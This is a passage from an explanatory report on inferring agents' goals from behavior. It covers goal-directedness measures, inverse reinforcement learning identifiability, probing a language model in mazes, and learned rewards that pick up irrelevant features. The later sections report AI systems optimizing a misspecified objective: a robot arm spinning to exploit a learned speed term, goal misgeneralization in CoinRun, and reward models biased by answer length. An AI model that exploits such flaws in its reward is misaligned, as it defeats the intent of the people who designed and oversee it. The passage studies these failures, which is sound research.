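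MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in MEG, which measures prediction only in the situations an agent encounters. Two agents with nearly identical policies can therefore have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid.

### Is the goal shorter than the behavior?

Another way to guard against restating rewards is to let the utility function depend on anything but charge it for its length. This makes sense because we can turn any utility function into a code for describing outcomes. Give outcome x a description of length

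L(x) = log₂ Z − u(x), where Z = Σ 2^u(x).

If tea has a utility of 2 and coffee and water have 1 each, then Z = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the descriptions take 1 bit for tea and 2 bits for each of the others. Better outcomes get shorter descriptions, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected description length. A utility function that only restates Nora's behavior is a code with an extremely short description for exactly what she did. Describing her behavior takes almost no bits, but only because the code already contains it, so a fair comparison has to include the length of the code.

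The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score of this kind. *PreDCA*, a blog post that explains the proposal, gives the probability that an agent has utility function U as

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / q(U),

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U and q(U) is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well on U as the agent does. (The post at first had the inequality in q(U) the wrong way round, until a reader noticed that this made good agents look bad.) On a logarithmic scale, a utility function gains −log₂ q(U) bits for being hard to satisfy by luck and loses K(U) bits for its length.

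The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Kosoy. Nora chooses between tea and coffee 20 times. A random policy tosses a coin for each choice, so all 2²⁰ sequences are equally likely. Suppose the utility function "tea is good" and the policy "always tea" each take 5 bits to describe, and that it takes 3 more bits to turn a description of what she did into a utility function that rewards exactly that.

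| What Nora does | Utility function | Bits gained | Length in bits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | Restating | 20 | About 23 | About −3 |
| 20 teas | Restating | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 teas | Likes tea | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 16 teas, 4 coffees | Restating | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 teas, 4 coffees | Likes tea | 7.4 | 5 | 2.4 |

The restating function always gains 20 bits, because only one sequence in about a million satisfies it. If Nora tosses coins, the function loses all 20 bits, because listing 20 coin tosses is usually the shortest way to describe them. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that saves 10 bits.

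The penalty fails when the policy is short. After 20 teas, the restating function has a net score of 12 bits, only 3 fewer than the sensible one, and this gap doesn't grow if she makes another thousand teas. A utility function that rewards a rock for lying still would get a net score of 992 bits after a thousand steps, which would make the rock look extremely goal-directed.

In the last two rows, where Nora sometimes slips and makes coffee, 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences have at least 16 teas, so the sensible function, on which she likes tea, gains 7.4 bits. The restating function needs 16.6 bits to specify how many coffees she made and on which mornings, plus the usual 3. The sensible function leads by 2 bits, or odds of about 4 to 1. With 800 teas in 1,000 choices, the net scores are about 278 for the sensible function and 270 for the restating one, so the odds are still below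 200 to 1.

### Comparing the goal with other policies

Kosoy's later measure deals with the rock. In her overview of her research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she still subtracts the length of the utility function, but she no longer compares the agent with random policies. If we hold the agent's beliefs fixed, the measure is

g(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well on U as π does. A utility function now scores well only if it is short and every policy that satisfies it equally well is long. In the full version, the measure also searches for the agent's beliefs and charges for their length.

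If a utility function only restates π, no other policy fully satisfies it, so the first term is K(π). The function has to contain a description of π, so K(U) is about the same and the difference is close to zero. The rock also scores about zero, because the policy of lying still is as short to describe as the goal of lying still. A chess champion could score highly, because the goal "win at chess" is short to describe, while a policy that wins as often may need a great deal of knowledge about the game.

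A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that some very capable agents might score low, because explicit optimization algorithms are short. For example, a program that examines every continuation of a chess game would play perfectly and is hardly longer than the rules, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure suited to agents with limited computing power, which might solve this problem.

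Kosoy presents her measure as a reason to reject Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behavior alone can't reveal a utility function. The measure does exclude the reward that only restates behavior more firmly than a simplicity prior does, but it does so by attributing to an agent only the goals that the agent pursues well. If someone hates tea and perversely makes it every day, the measure implies that they want tea, because it leaves out planners that aim for the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and their theorem doesn't rule out making one.

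The assumption is least reliable for people who make many mistakes, and those are the people an assistant could help most. Kosoy acknowledges a version of this problem. She expects an observer to recover the utility function exactly only as g goes to infinity, but an agent in that limit is already optimal and needs no help. At any finite g, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the assistant's gains from better planning. She also conjectured that two utility functions that make the same ideal agent optimal must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but later noted that this was false as stated, though other versions might hold.

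### Agents and devices

We can also compare the utility function with explanations that don't mention goals. MacDermott and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg that calculates the probability that a system is an "agent" pursuing a goal or "just a device". On the agent side, the method gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability and assumes that the agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. By Bayes' rule,

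odds of agent to device = prior odds × (probability of the behavior if agent / probability of the behavior if device).

Suppose a mouse is in a maze with 100 junctions, each with two ways to go. A device explanation that lists which way the mouse turns at each junction takes 100 bits. "It takes the shortest route to the cheese" might take 20 bits, and it also predicts what the mouse will do if we move the cheese. For a thermostat, the device explanation is shorter, because adding that the thermostat wants something only lengthens "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees".

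This comparison depends on what counts as a device. If any program does, then a program that finds the shortest route to the cheese is also a device, and its description is about as long as the agent explanation. The evidence for agency then can't exceed a fixed number of bits, however long we watch. The comparison is more informative if devices have to be simple reflexes, but then someone has to decide which programs are simple enough.

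### Testing language model agents

Language models can now act as agents, and researchers have begun to measure how goal-directed they are. A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be pursuing the goal, so in 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues used a measure that accounts for what the model can do. Similarly, we would suspect that someone who can run a mile in six minutes isn't trying if she takes ten. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

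Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize their results this way in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They combined behavioral tests with an examination of the model's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a maze to a goal square, one step at a time. The model saw the whole maze as text. There were 300 mazes, with sides of 7 to 15 squares and layouts ranging from open floors to dense walls, and the model attempted each one 10 times.

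The model took a best possible step 97 percent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 percent in the largest. The figure was 100 percent on open floors and 67 percent in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, but none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. These tests help rule out gerrymandered explanations because they would probably have exposed a strong preference for the goal only when it lies to the left.

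A further test did find that an irrelevant object affected the model's behavior. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong steps were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The model reached the goal in 71 percent of these attempts, compared with 76 percent in the same mazes without a key.

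Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. But we can't tell from its steps alone whether its reward function gives keys a small value, or values only the goal while its planner mistakenly steers it toward keys.

Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes on a middle layer of the network identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's steps made sense on this decoded map. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 58 percent were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from failing to pursue the goal.

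This evidence is weaker than it seems. On open ground, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so some wrong steps would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. For most maze sizes and densities, the decoded map also explained fewer of the model's steps than the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues got higher figures by allowing 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the model and the goal. But if a step counts as right when it fits any candidate, adding candidates can raise the figure but never lower it. Selten's score would correct for this by subtracting the share of random steps that would also count as right.

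The probes also picked up traces of plans. Using the model's activity just after it had finished reasoning, they predicted its next step correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Using activity from before it reasoned, they predicted all five of its next steps correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to see whether it would act as if its own position or the goal's were different. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the model's answer. They therefore leave open whether the decoded map guides the model's steps.

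## What assumptions let inverse reinforcement learning recover a usable reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans, so only the reward is left to infer. For example, if a language model in a maze detours to a useless key, an observer who assumes that it plans perfectly can conclude that it values keys. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can fit any policy when the planner is unknown. Assuming a known planner rules out most of these rewards, but some contrived ones still fit. Researchers have since tried to exclude those by restricting the reward, watching the agent in several environments, or fixing part of the reward in advance.

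### Zero reward and the first remedies

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 for an agent that plans perfectly and whose reward depends only on the state. A reward fits such an agent's policy if no other action in any state would lead to a higher total. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's condition as

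(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward received one step later counts γ times as much. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state under its policy π. P_π averages these totals over the states that the policy's action can lead to, and P_a does the same for action a. The condition is a set of linear inequalities, so a computer can easily find rewards that satisfy it. But R = 0 always satisfies it, because when no state has any reward, all actions are equally good.

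Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward with a large *margin*, meaning that the agent's actions are much better than the alternatives under that reward. They also subtracted a penalty for the total size of the rewards, which keeps most states at zero unless a reward there widens the margin enough to outweigh the penalty. A reward of zero in every state has no margin, so it scores lower than any reward whose margin exceeds its penalty.

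Neither remedy favors a plain liking for tea over Nora's bus clause. A plain liking for tea gives 1 to tea on every kind of morning and 0 to coffee. The bus clause gives 1 to tea on ordinary mornings, 1 to coffee when a multiple-of-seven bus goes past, and 0 otherwise. Each reward has two ones and two zeros, so the size penalty is the same. If Nora made coffee on every multiple-of-seven morning, the clause would also have the better margin. Rawat and Rust report a related objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that margin methods assume the demonstrated behavior is clearly better than the alternatives, even though real demonstrations contain mistakes. If Nora made coffee by mistake, such a method would still try to fit a reward that made coffee the better choice that morning.

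### Restricting the reward

Many IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of a few *features*. If the only features are "tea" and "coffee", no choice of weights can express the bus clause or a restating reward. But *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) points out that linearity alone excludes nothing, because any reward is linear if we allow one feature for every combination it could distinguish.

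With a fixed list of features, an observer can imitate an agent without finding the right weights. Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that matching the agent's expected feature totals is enough, since two policies with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights. Nora had eight teas and two coffees over ten mornings. A machine that made eight teas and two coffees, but with the coffees on different days, would serve her just as well unless she cares about something that is not on the list.

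*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that feature weights can be learned quickly from demonstrations. A suitably weighted squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The guarantee also covers cases where the feature list leaves out something important, but the method then approaches the best fit available with the listed features, which may be far from what the agent wants.

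Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, replaces a strict list with a prior probability for each reward and updates it on the behavior. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under one such prior, which favors rewards with many zeros. But a prior that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution gives the bus clause and a plain liking for tea equal probability, because they contain the same numbers in a different order. The prior has to link states to make the clause less probable, so that two cups of coffee that differ only in the bus outside probably have similar rewards.

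Ziebart and colleagues developed *maximum entropy IRL* in 2008 and 2010. Of all the policies that match the agent's feature totals, their method picks the most random one, to avoid assuming more than the data require. This policy describes a noisily rational agent that weighs each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The parameter λ, equal to 1/β in the formula for goal-directedness, sets how random the agent is. In a test on Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of unseen routes. Under this model, the reward no longer has to explain Nora's coffees, and zero reward fits only someone who chooses at random.

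A reward that only restates the agent's policy still fits a noisily rational agent perfectly, since we can set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting a policy directly, so IRL becomes imitation learning if the observer allows every such reward.

The table shows what each assumption excludes by itself:

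| Assumption | Zero reward | Bus clause | Restating reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only "tea" and "coffee" as features | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Reward depends only on the state | Allowed | Allowed if the state includes the bus and the drink | Excluded unless the state records the action |
| Prior that treats each state separately | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
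| Noisy rationality | Excluded unless choices are random | Allowed | Allowed |

### Moving the reward to another moment

A reward can also predict an agent's behavior correctly but be wrong about which moments the agent values. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to construct such rewards. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions are

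[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's total from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Changing the reward this way is called *potential shaping*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that it doesn't change a noisily rational agent's choice probabilities either.

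Suppose Nora leaves home and can turn left to a café or right to a park, and she stays wherever she arrives. Each step in the café is worth 2 to her and each step in the park is worth 1. The turns are worth nothing. With γ = ½, staying in the café is worth 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 and staying in the park is worth 2. Both are one step away, which halves their values, so turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth 1.

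Let Φ be 0 at home, 4 in the café and 2 in the park. The reward for turning left rises by ½ × 4 − 0 = 2, and the reward for turning right rises by 1. The reward for each step in the café changes by ½ × 4 − 4 = −2, and the reward for each step in the park changes by −1.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 2 |
| Turning right | 0 | 1 |
| Each step in the café | 2 | 0 |
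| Each step in the park | 1 | 0 |
| Total for left, old roads | 2 | 2 |
| Total for right, old roads | 1 | 1 |
| Total for left, new roads | 1 | 2 |
| Total for right, new roads | 2 | 1 |

Under the shaped reward, Nora doesn't care about the café and just enjoys turning left. Both rewards predict the same behavior until the town changes its roads so that left leads to the park and right leads to the café. Nora would then turn right under the original reward but still turn left under the shaped one.

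The equivalence fails here because we wrote the shaped reward as a fixed number for each turn. If we recalculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from wherever she arrives, the new roads give her 1 for turning left and 2 for turning right, and both rewards agree again. But an observer who infers a separate reward for each state and action cannot tell that the original 2 for turning left came from reaching the café.

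A restating reward is an extreme case of shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a noisily rational policy π in a known environment:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

T gives the probability of each next state, and v can be any function of the state. Setting v to each state's true value to the agent gives the true reward, while setting v to zero leaves only the logarithm of the policy, which is the restating reward. These two rewards differ only by a potential. Cao and colleagues also explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

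### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring the rewards of a perfect planner. *Representational* ambiguity remains after every possible experiment. Adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change what the agent does, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) represent the same preferences. No experiment can rule out zero reward either, because an agent with no preferences might happen to behave like one that has them. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because the observer has not yet tested the agent in the right environment.

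Amin and Singh prove that if rewards depend only on states and the experimenter can choose any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to remove the experimental ambiguity. To see how so few could be enough, suppose Nora is in the park and the experimenter offers her a ride that ends in the café with probability p and otherwise at home, where she will have to stay. Home is worth 0 per step, and the park's value is halfway between home's and the café's. If she plans perfectly, she therefore takes the ride whenever p is above ½. Each offer can halve the range in which that threshold might lie, so ten offers locate it to within about a thousandth.

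Cao and colleagues need less control over the environment but assume that the agent is noisily rational and that the observer knows λ. They prove that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors in a suitable environment, determine the reward up to a constant. The scale is no longer ambiguous, because larger rewards make the agent's mistakes rarer. With λ = 1, the rewards in Nora's example predict:

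| Situation | Chance of turning left, original reward | Chance of turning left, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old roads, γ = 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| New roads, γ = 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Old roads, γ = 0.9 | 99.99% | 73% |

The shaped reward fits the first row because its numbers already include the consequences of each turn. Changing the roads alters those consequences, and making Nora more patient alters how much she cares about them, but the reward's numbers stay the same. Varying the roads or her patience therefore exposes contrived rewards when the observer knows the planner. If the planner could change along with the roads, changes in the planner could explain any of these percentages.

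*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain how Cao and colleagues require the two environments to differ. We cannot identify the reward if we can shape it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second and get the same result both times, apart from trivial constants. The new roads alone do not meet this condition. Nora never returns home, so a bonus for being there, received whichever way she turns, would not affect her choices on either map. To measure that bonus, we need an action that takes her home on one map and somewhere else on the other, such as leaving the café by a door that leads home before the roadworks and to the park afterwards.

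*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test a computer can run. With n states there are 2n unknown values, one for each state in each environment. The observer needs 2n − 1 independent equations, since a constant added everywhere can't be determined. Each action available in a state supplies one equation. Nora's three states require five. Her original map supplies four (two turns, staying in the café and staying in the park), and the café door supplies the fifth. In practice, an observer has to estimate where actions lead, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can change the test's result.

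They also prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of environments if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and of everything else in the state. The weather and the stock market are often modeled this way, and so is the bus outside Nora's window. We can add 5 points to her reward on every morning when a bus whose number is a multiple of seven goes past, whatever she drinks, and her behavior will be the same in every environment.

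Despite this ambiguity, Nora's behavior can still rule out the original bus clause, because that clause changes how tea compares with coffee. If the drink has no later effects, an observer who knows that Nora is noisily rational can infer that comparison from how often she makes each drink on each kind of morning. The observer still can't tell whether she likes the number itself. This doesn't matter for an assistant that only makes drinks, but one that could reroute buses might send those numbered in multiples of seven down her street for no good reason.

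The same need for variation arises when the agent is responding to somebody else. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a noisily rational follower responds, such as a ranger patrolling against a poacher. If the ranger never changes her patrol, the poacher's behavior reveals only his average reward for each area. Suppose she spends half her time in the north, and entering the south is always worth 0 to the poacher. The following figures are illustrative:

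| Poacher's reward in the north | Average, ranger there 50% of the time | Chance he goes north | Average, ranger there 90% of the time | Chance he goes north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 if she is there, 6 if not | 1 | 73% | −3 | 5% |
| 0 if she is there, 2 if not | 1 | 73% | 0.2 | 55% |

She can't tell whether guarding the north would deter him, however long she keeps the 50 percent patrol. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from a fixed strategy is enough to choose a good strategy. Their method varies the leader's strategy to get informative responses from the follower. With this method, the leader's loss from not knowing the follower's reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

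### Fixing one action's reward

Economists often cannot change the environment, so they set part of the reward by assumption instead. Their results carry over to maximum entropy IRL because, as Kang proves, the economists' usual model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum entropy IRL when the tastes hidden from the observer have a particular distribution and matching scale.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor, and the reward of one action in each state can recover the whole reward. The action whose reward is known is now often called the *anchor action*. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in installments, where the researchers use stopping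 as the anchor and assume its reward is 0.

We can follow the three steps of Kang's proof on the original roads. Assume we know that turning right gives a reward of 0, each step in the café gives 2 and each step in the park gives 1.

1. Nora turns left 73 percent of the time. The log-odds are 1, so the total for left is 1 higher than the total for right.
2. The park is worth 4 × ½ = 2 in all, so the total for right is 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, and the total for left is 2.
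3. The café is worth 4 in all and is one step away, which accounts for ½ × 4 = 2. The left turn itself must therefore be worth 0.

If we wrongly set all three anchors to 0, the same steps give the left turn a reward of 1. That reward also predicts 73 percent on the old roads, but it still predicts 73 percent after the roadworks, when the right answer is 27 percent.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust say it is "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the anchor doesn't limit which behavior the model can fit, but for the same reason, no behavior in the same environment can reveal a wrong anchor. Rawat and Rust's warning matters more for predicting the effect of new roads. They add that some predictions are safe even without an anchor. For example, if Nora got an extra reward of 1 for turning left on the old roads, the original and shaped rewards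 would both predict that she turns left 88 percent of the time.

Justin Fu and colleagues tried to learn the split between reward and potential instead of fixing it. Their method, *adversarial IRL*, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a learning agent. The classifier scores each move by a reward for the current state plus a shaping term, and the observer keeps only the reward. Rawat and Rust describe one experiment in which the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by a related imitation method failed completely, while one trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned to crawl.

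Kang shows that this method's guarantee needs four conditions. The true reward must depend only on states, each action must have only one possible outcome in a given state, the possible moves must connect the states closely enough, and training must reach its exact optimum. Nora's original map fails the third condition because no road leads to her home. Her shaped reward fails the first because it rewards the turns. The ant experiment is good evidence that the method can work outside these conditions, but we can't tell from it when the method will work.

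An observer who has neither varied environments nor a reliable anchor could choose a reward from the middle of the compatible set. Cao and colleagues' formula suggests that this could yield only the restating reward, λ ln π(a | s), because the v terms cancel when we average over functions v spread evenly around zero. We could change the average by limiting the size of the rewards instead of v, but we would need a reason for those limits. Lazzati and Metelli's rule of minimizing the worst-case loss avoids averaging, but its result also depends on which rewards we count as possible.

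### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

Even a correct reward may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new environment, because the agent's choices also depend on what it expects to happen there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem and removes most of the others by assuming that the observer sees the agent's utility directly, that the agent chooses what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about what each action does in the training environment are correct.

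In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI is about to treat patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Two models of the world fit everything that happened in training but disagree about these patients:

| | Success in training, both models | Success with the second drug, first model | Success with the second drug, second model |
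|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose treatment 1 if it believes the first model and treatment 0 if it believes the second. Its past behavior does not show which model it believes.

The size of the uncertainty depends on how much of the new situation the training data covered. In training, 40 percent of patients already had healthy blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. These patients all recovered under treatment 1, and half recovered under treatment 0. The AI could believe anything about how the other 60 percent would respond once the drug corrected their blood pressure, so it may expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of cases and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

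Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action if and only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. If 95 percent of the training patients had had healthy blood pressure, the range between each treatment's worst and best cases would be only 5 points wide. The observer could then rule out the worse treatment whenever the two worst cases were more than 5 points apart.

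## Do learned rewards pick up irrelevant facts in practice?

Learned rewards often depend on facts the person did not care about, even when they predict the person's choices almost perfectly. Nobody contrives these rewards. They arise because an irrelevant fact happens to go along with a relevant one in the data, as sevens went along with coffee in Nora's kitchen. Most of the evidence comes from *preference learning*, in which a person compares pairs of behaviors instead of demonstrating the right one. The learner usually assumes that the person is noisily rational, so the probability of choosing B over A is

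exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two behaviors. It then looks for the reward that makes the person's choices most probable.

### The robot that learned to spin

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which decided every comparison in place of a human judge.

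The researchers recorded 324 attempts by robots that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. Comparing every pair of attempts gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a neural network to these, checked it on 1,770 comparisons of other recordings, and then trained a new robot to maximize the learned reward.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
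|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. This behavior scored an average of 45 points under the learned reward, while a robot that had learned to reach the target scored only 3, so the spinning was not a failure to maximize that reward.

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target and on how much torque the arm uses. The network's inputs also included joint angles, the target's coordinates, and joint speeds, which are *distractor features* because they have no effect on the true reward. In the recordings, faster joints went with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm on the recordings because none of the arms spun very fast. But a robot that is free to maximize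 the learned reward can spin much faster, until the speed term outweighs everything else. The check on new comparisons didn't reveal the problem because the arms in those recordings were just as slow.

Removing all the distractors drastically improved the Reacher robot's performance, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 comparisons helped much less, raising success only from 4 to 10 percent.

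In Feeding, removing the distractors did not help. The robot should minimize the distance between spoon and mouth, but in most recordings the spoon approached from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is 10 when it is 10 centimeters in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimeters behind it. In front of the face, "a smaller distance is better" and "a smaller number is better" rank positions the same way. The network learned something like the second rule, under which −10 is better than 0, so the robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the patient's head. The patient does care about the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so no list of relevant features would have excluded this mistake.

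A feature list can also be too short. In one version of Feeding, the learned reward led to 97 percent success when the network's input included all the relevant features. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food, success fell to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward failed even when the input included every relevant feature and no distractors. Scratching requires touching the right spot, moving a little between touches and not pressing too hard, and the network did not learn this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

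### Coins, ripples and yellow keys

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning, the agent's task is to collect a coin, which is always on the right in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites it as a standard case of *goal misgeneralization*, because agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. An observer who watched only the training levels could not tell which goal the agent had learned, but seeing it play one level with the coin on the left would help a great deal.

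Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks to study the same confusion in learned rewards. In three, the agent walks to a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a sign of success, so a learner may conclude that the person likes still water. In the other three, during training, either the goal was usually in one place or the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow, but this pattern did not hold during testing.

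Their remedy is to ask the person about the recording whose rank would most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The person's answers place that recording in a single ordered list, and each placement implies a comparison with every other recording in the list.

In a water task with lava to avoid, the average score over five runs rose from 8.7 with the standard method to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The standard method's scores varied so much because it found the real goal in some runs and the spurious one in others. The gains were small in the key task (10.6 to 11.5), and every method did badly in a task that involved finding the right door. With only five runs each, the statistical evidence is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The improved method also needs some recordings in which the agent meets one goal but not the other. If the agent stops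 only at the goal, no questions about the recordings can distinguish still water from success.

### Asking about neglected features

A learner can also wrongly ignore something that matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't mind about the laptop or wasn't attending to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

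exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully she attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects what she does, so a product near zero may mean either that she doesn't care or that she wasn't attending. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from mistakes, on the scale of a single feature.

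The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It tells the person that it is uncertain about one of these features and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it assumes that the person attended to that feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones.

In simulations, these questions generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then tested the idea on 12 people with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. But when the researchers weighted the demonstrations the same way in all three conditions, the differences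 were no longer statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from the robot's information about what the person had been attending to, and less from better demonstrations. The participants were told in advance to care about all four features, so the study did not test whether the robot can recognize real indifference.

When the simulated table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, a language model first removed the features that a typical person would not care about. The robot would therefore never ask about the fork, even if somebody did care about it. Lewis's presumptions about what people want work in much the same way, and can also miss unusual preferences.

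### Length, confidence and Harry Potter

Companies train language models with *reward models*, networks that score answers and have usually learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these for irrelevant influences. To test for length, they generated three answers to school math problems: a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length (170 to 185 words on average), and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. A good reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

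The oldest of the five models could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it often scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave longer math answers lower scores.

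Fein and colleagues found other biases too:

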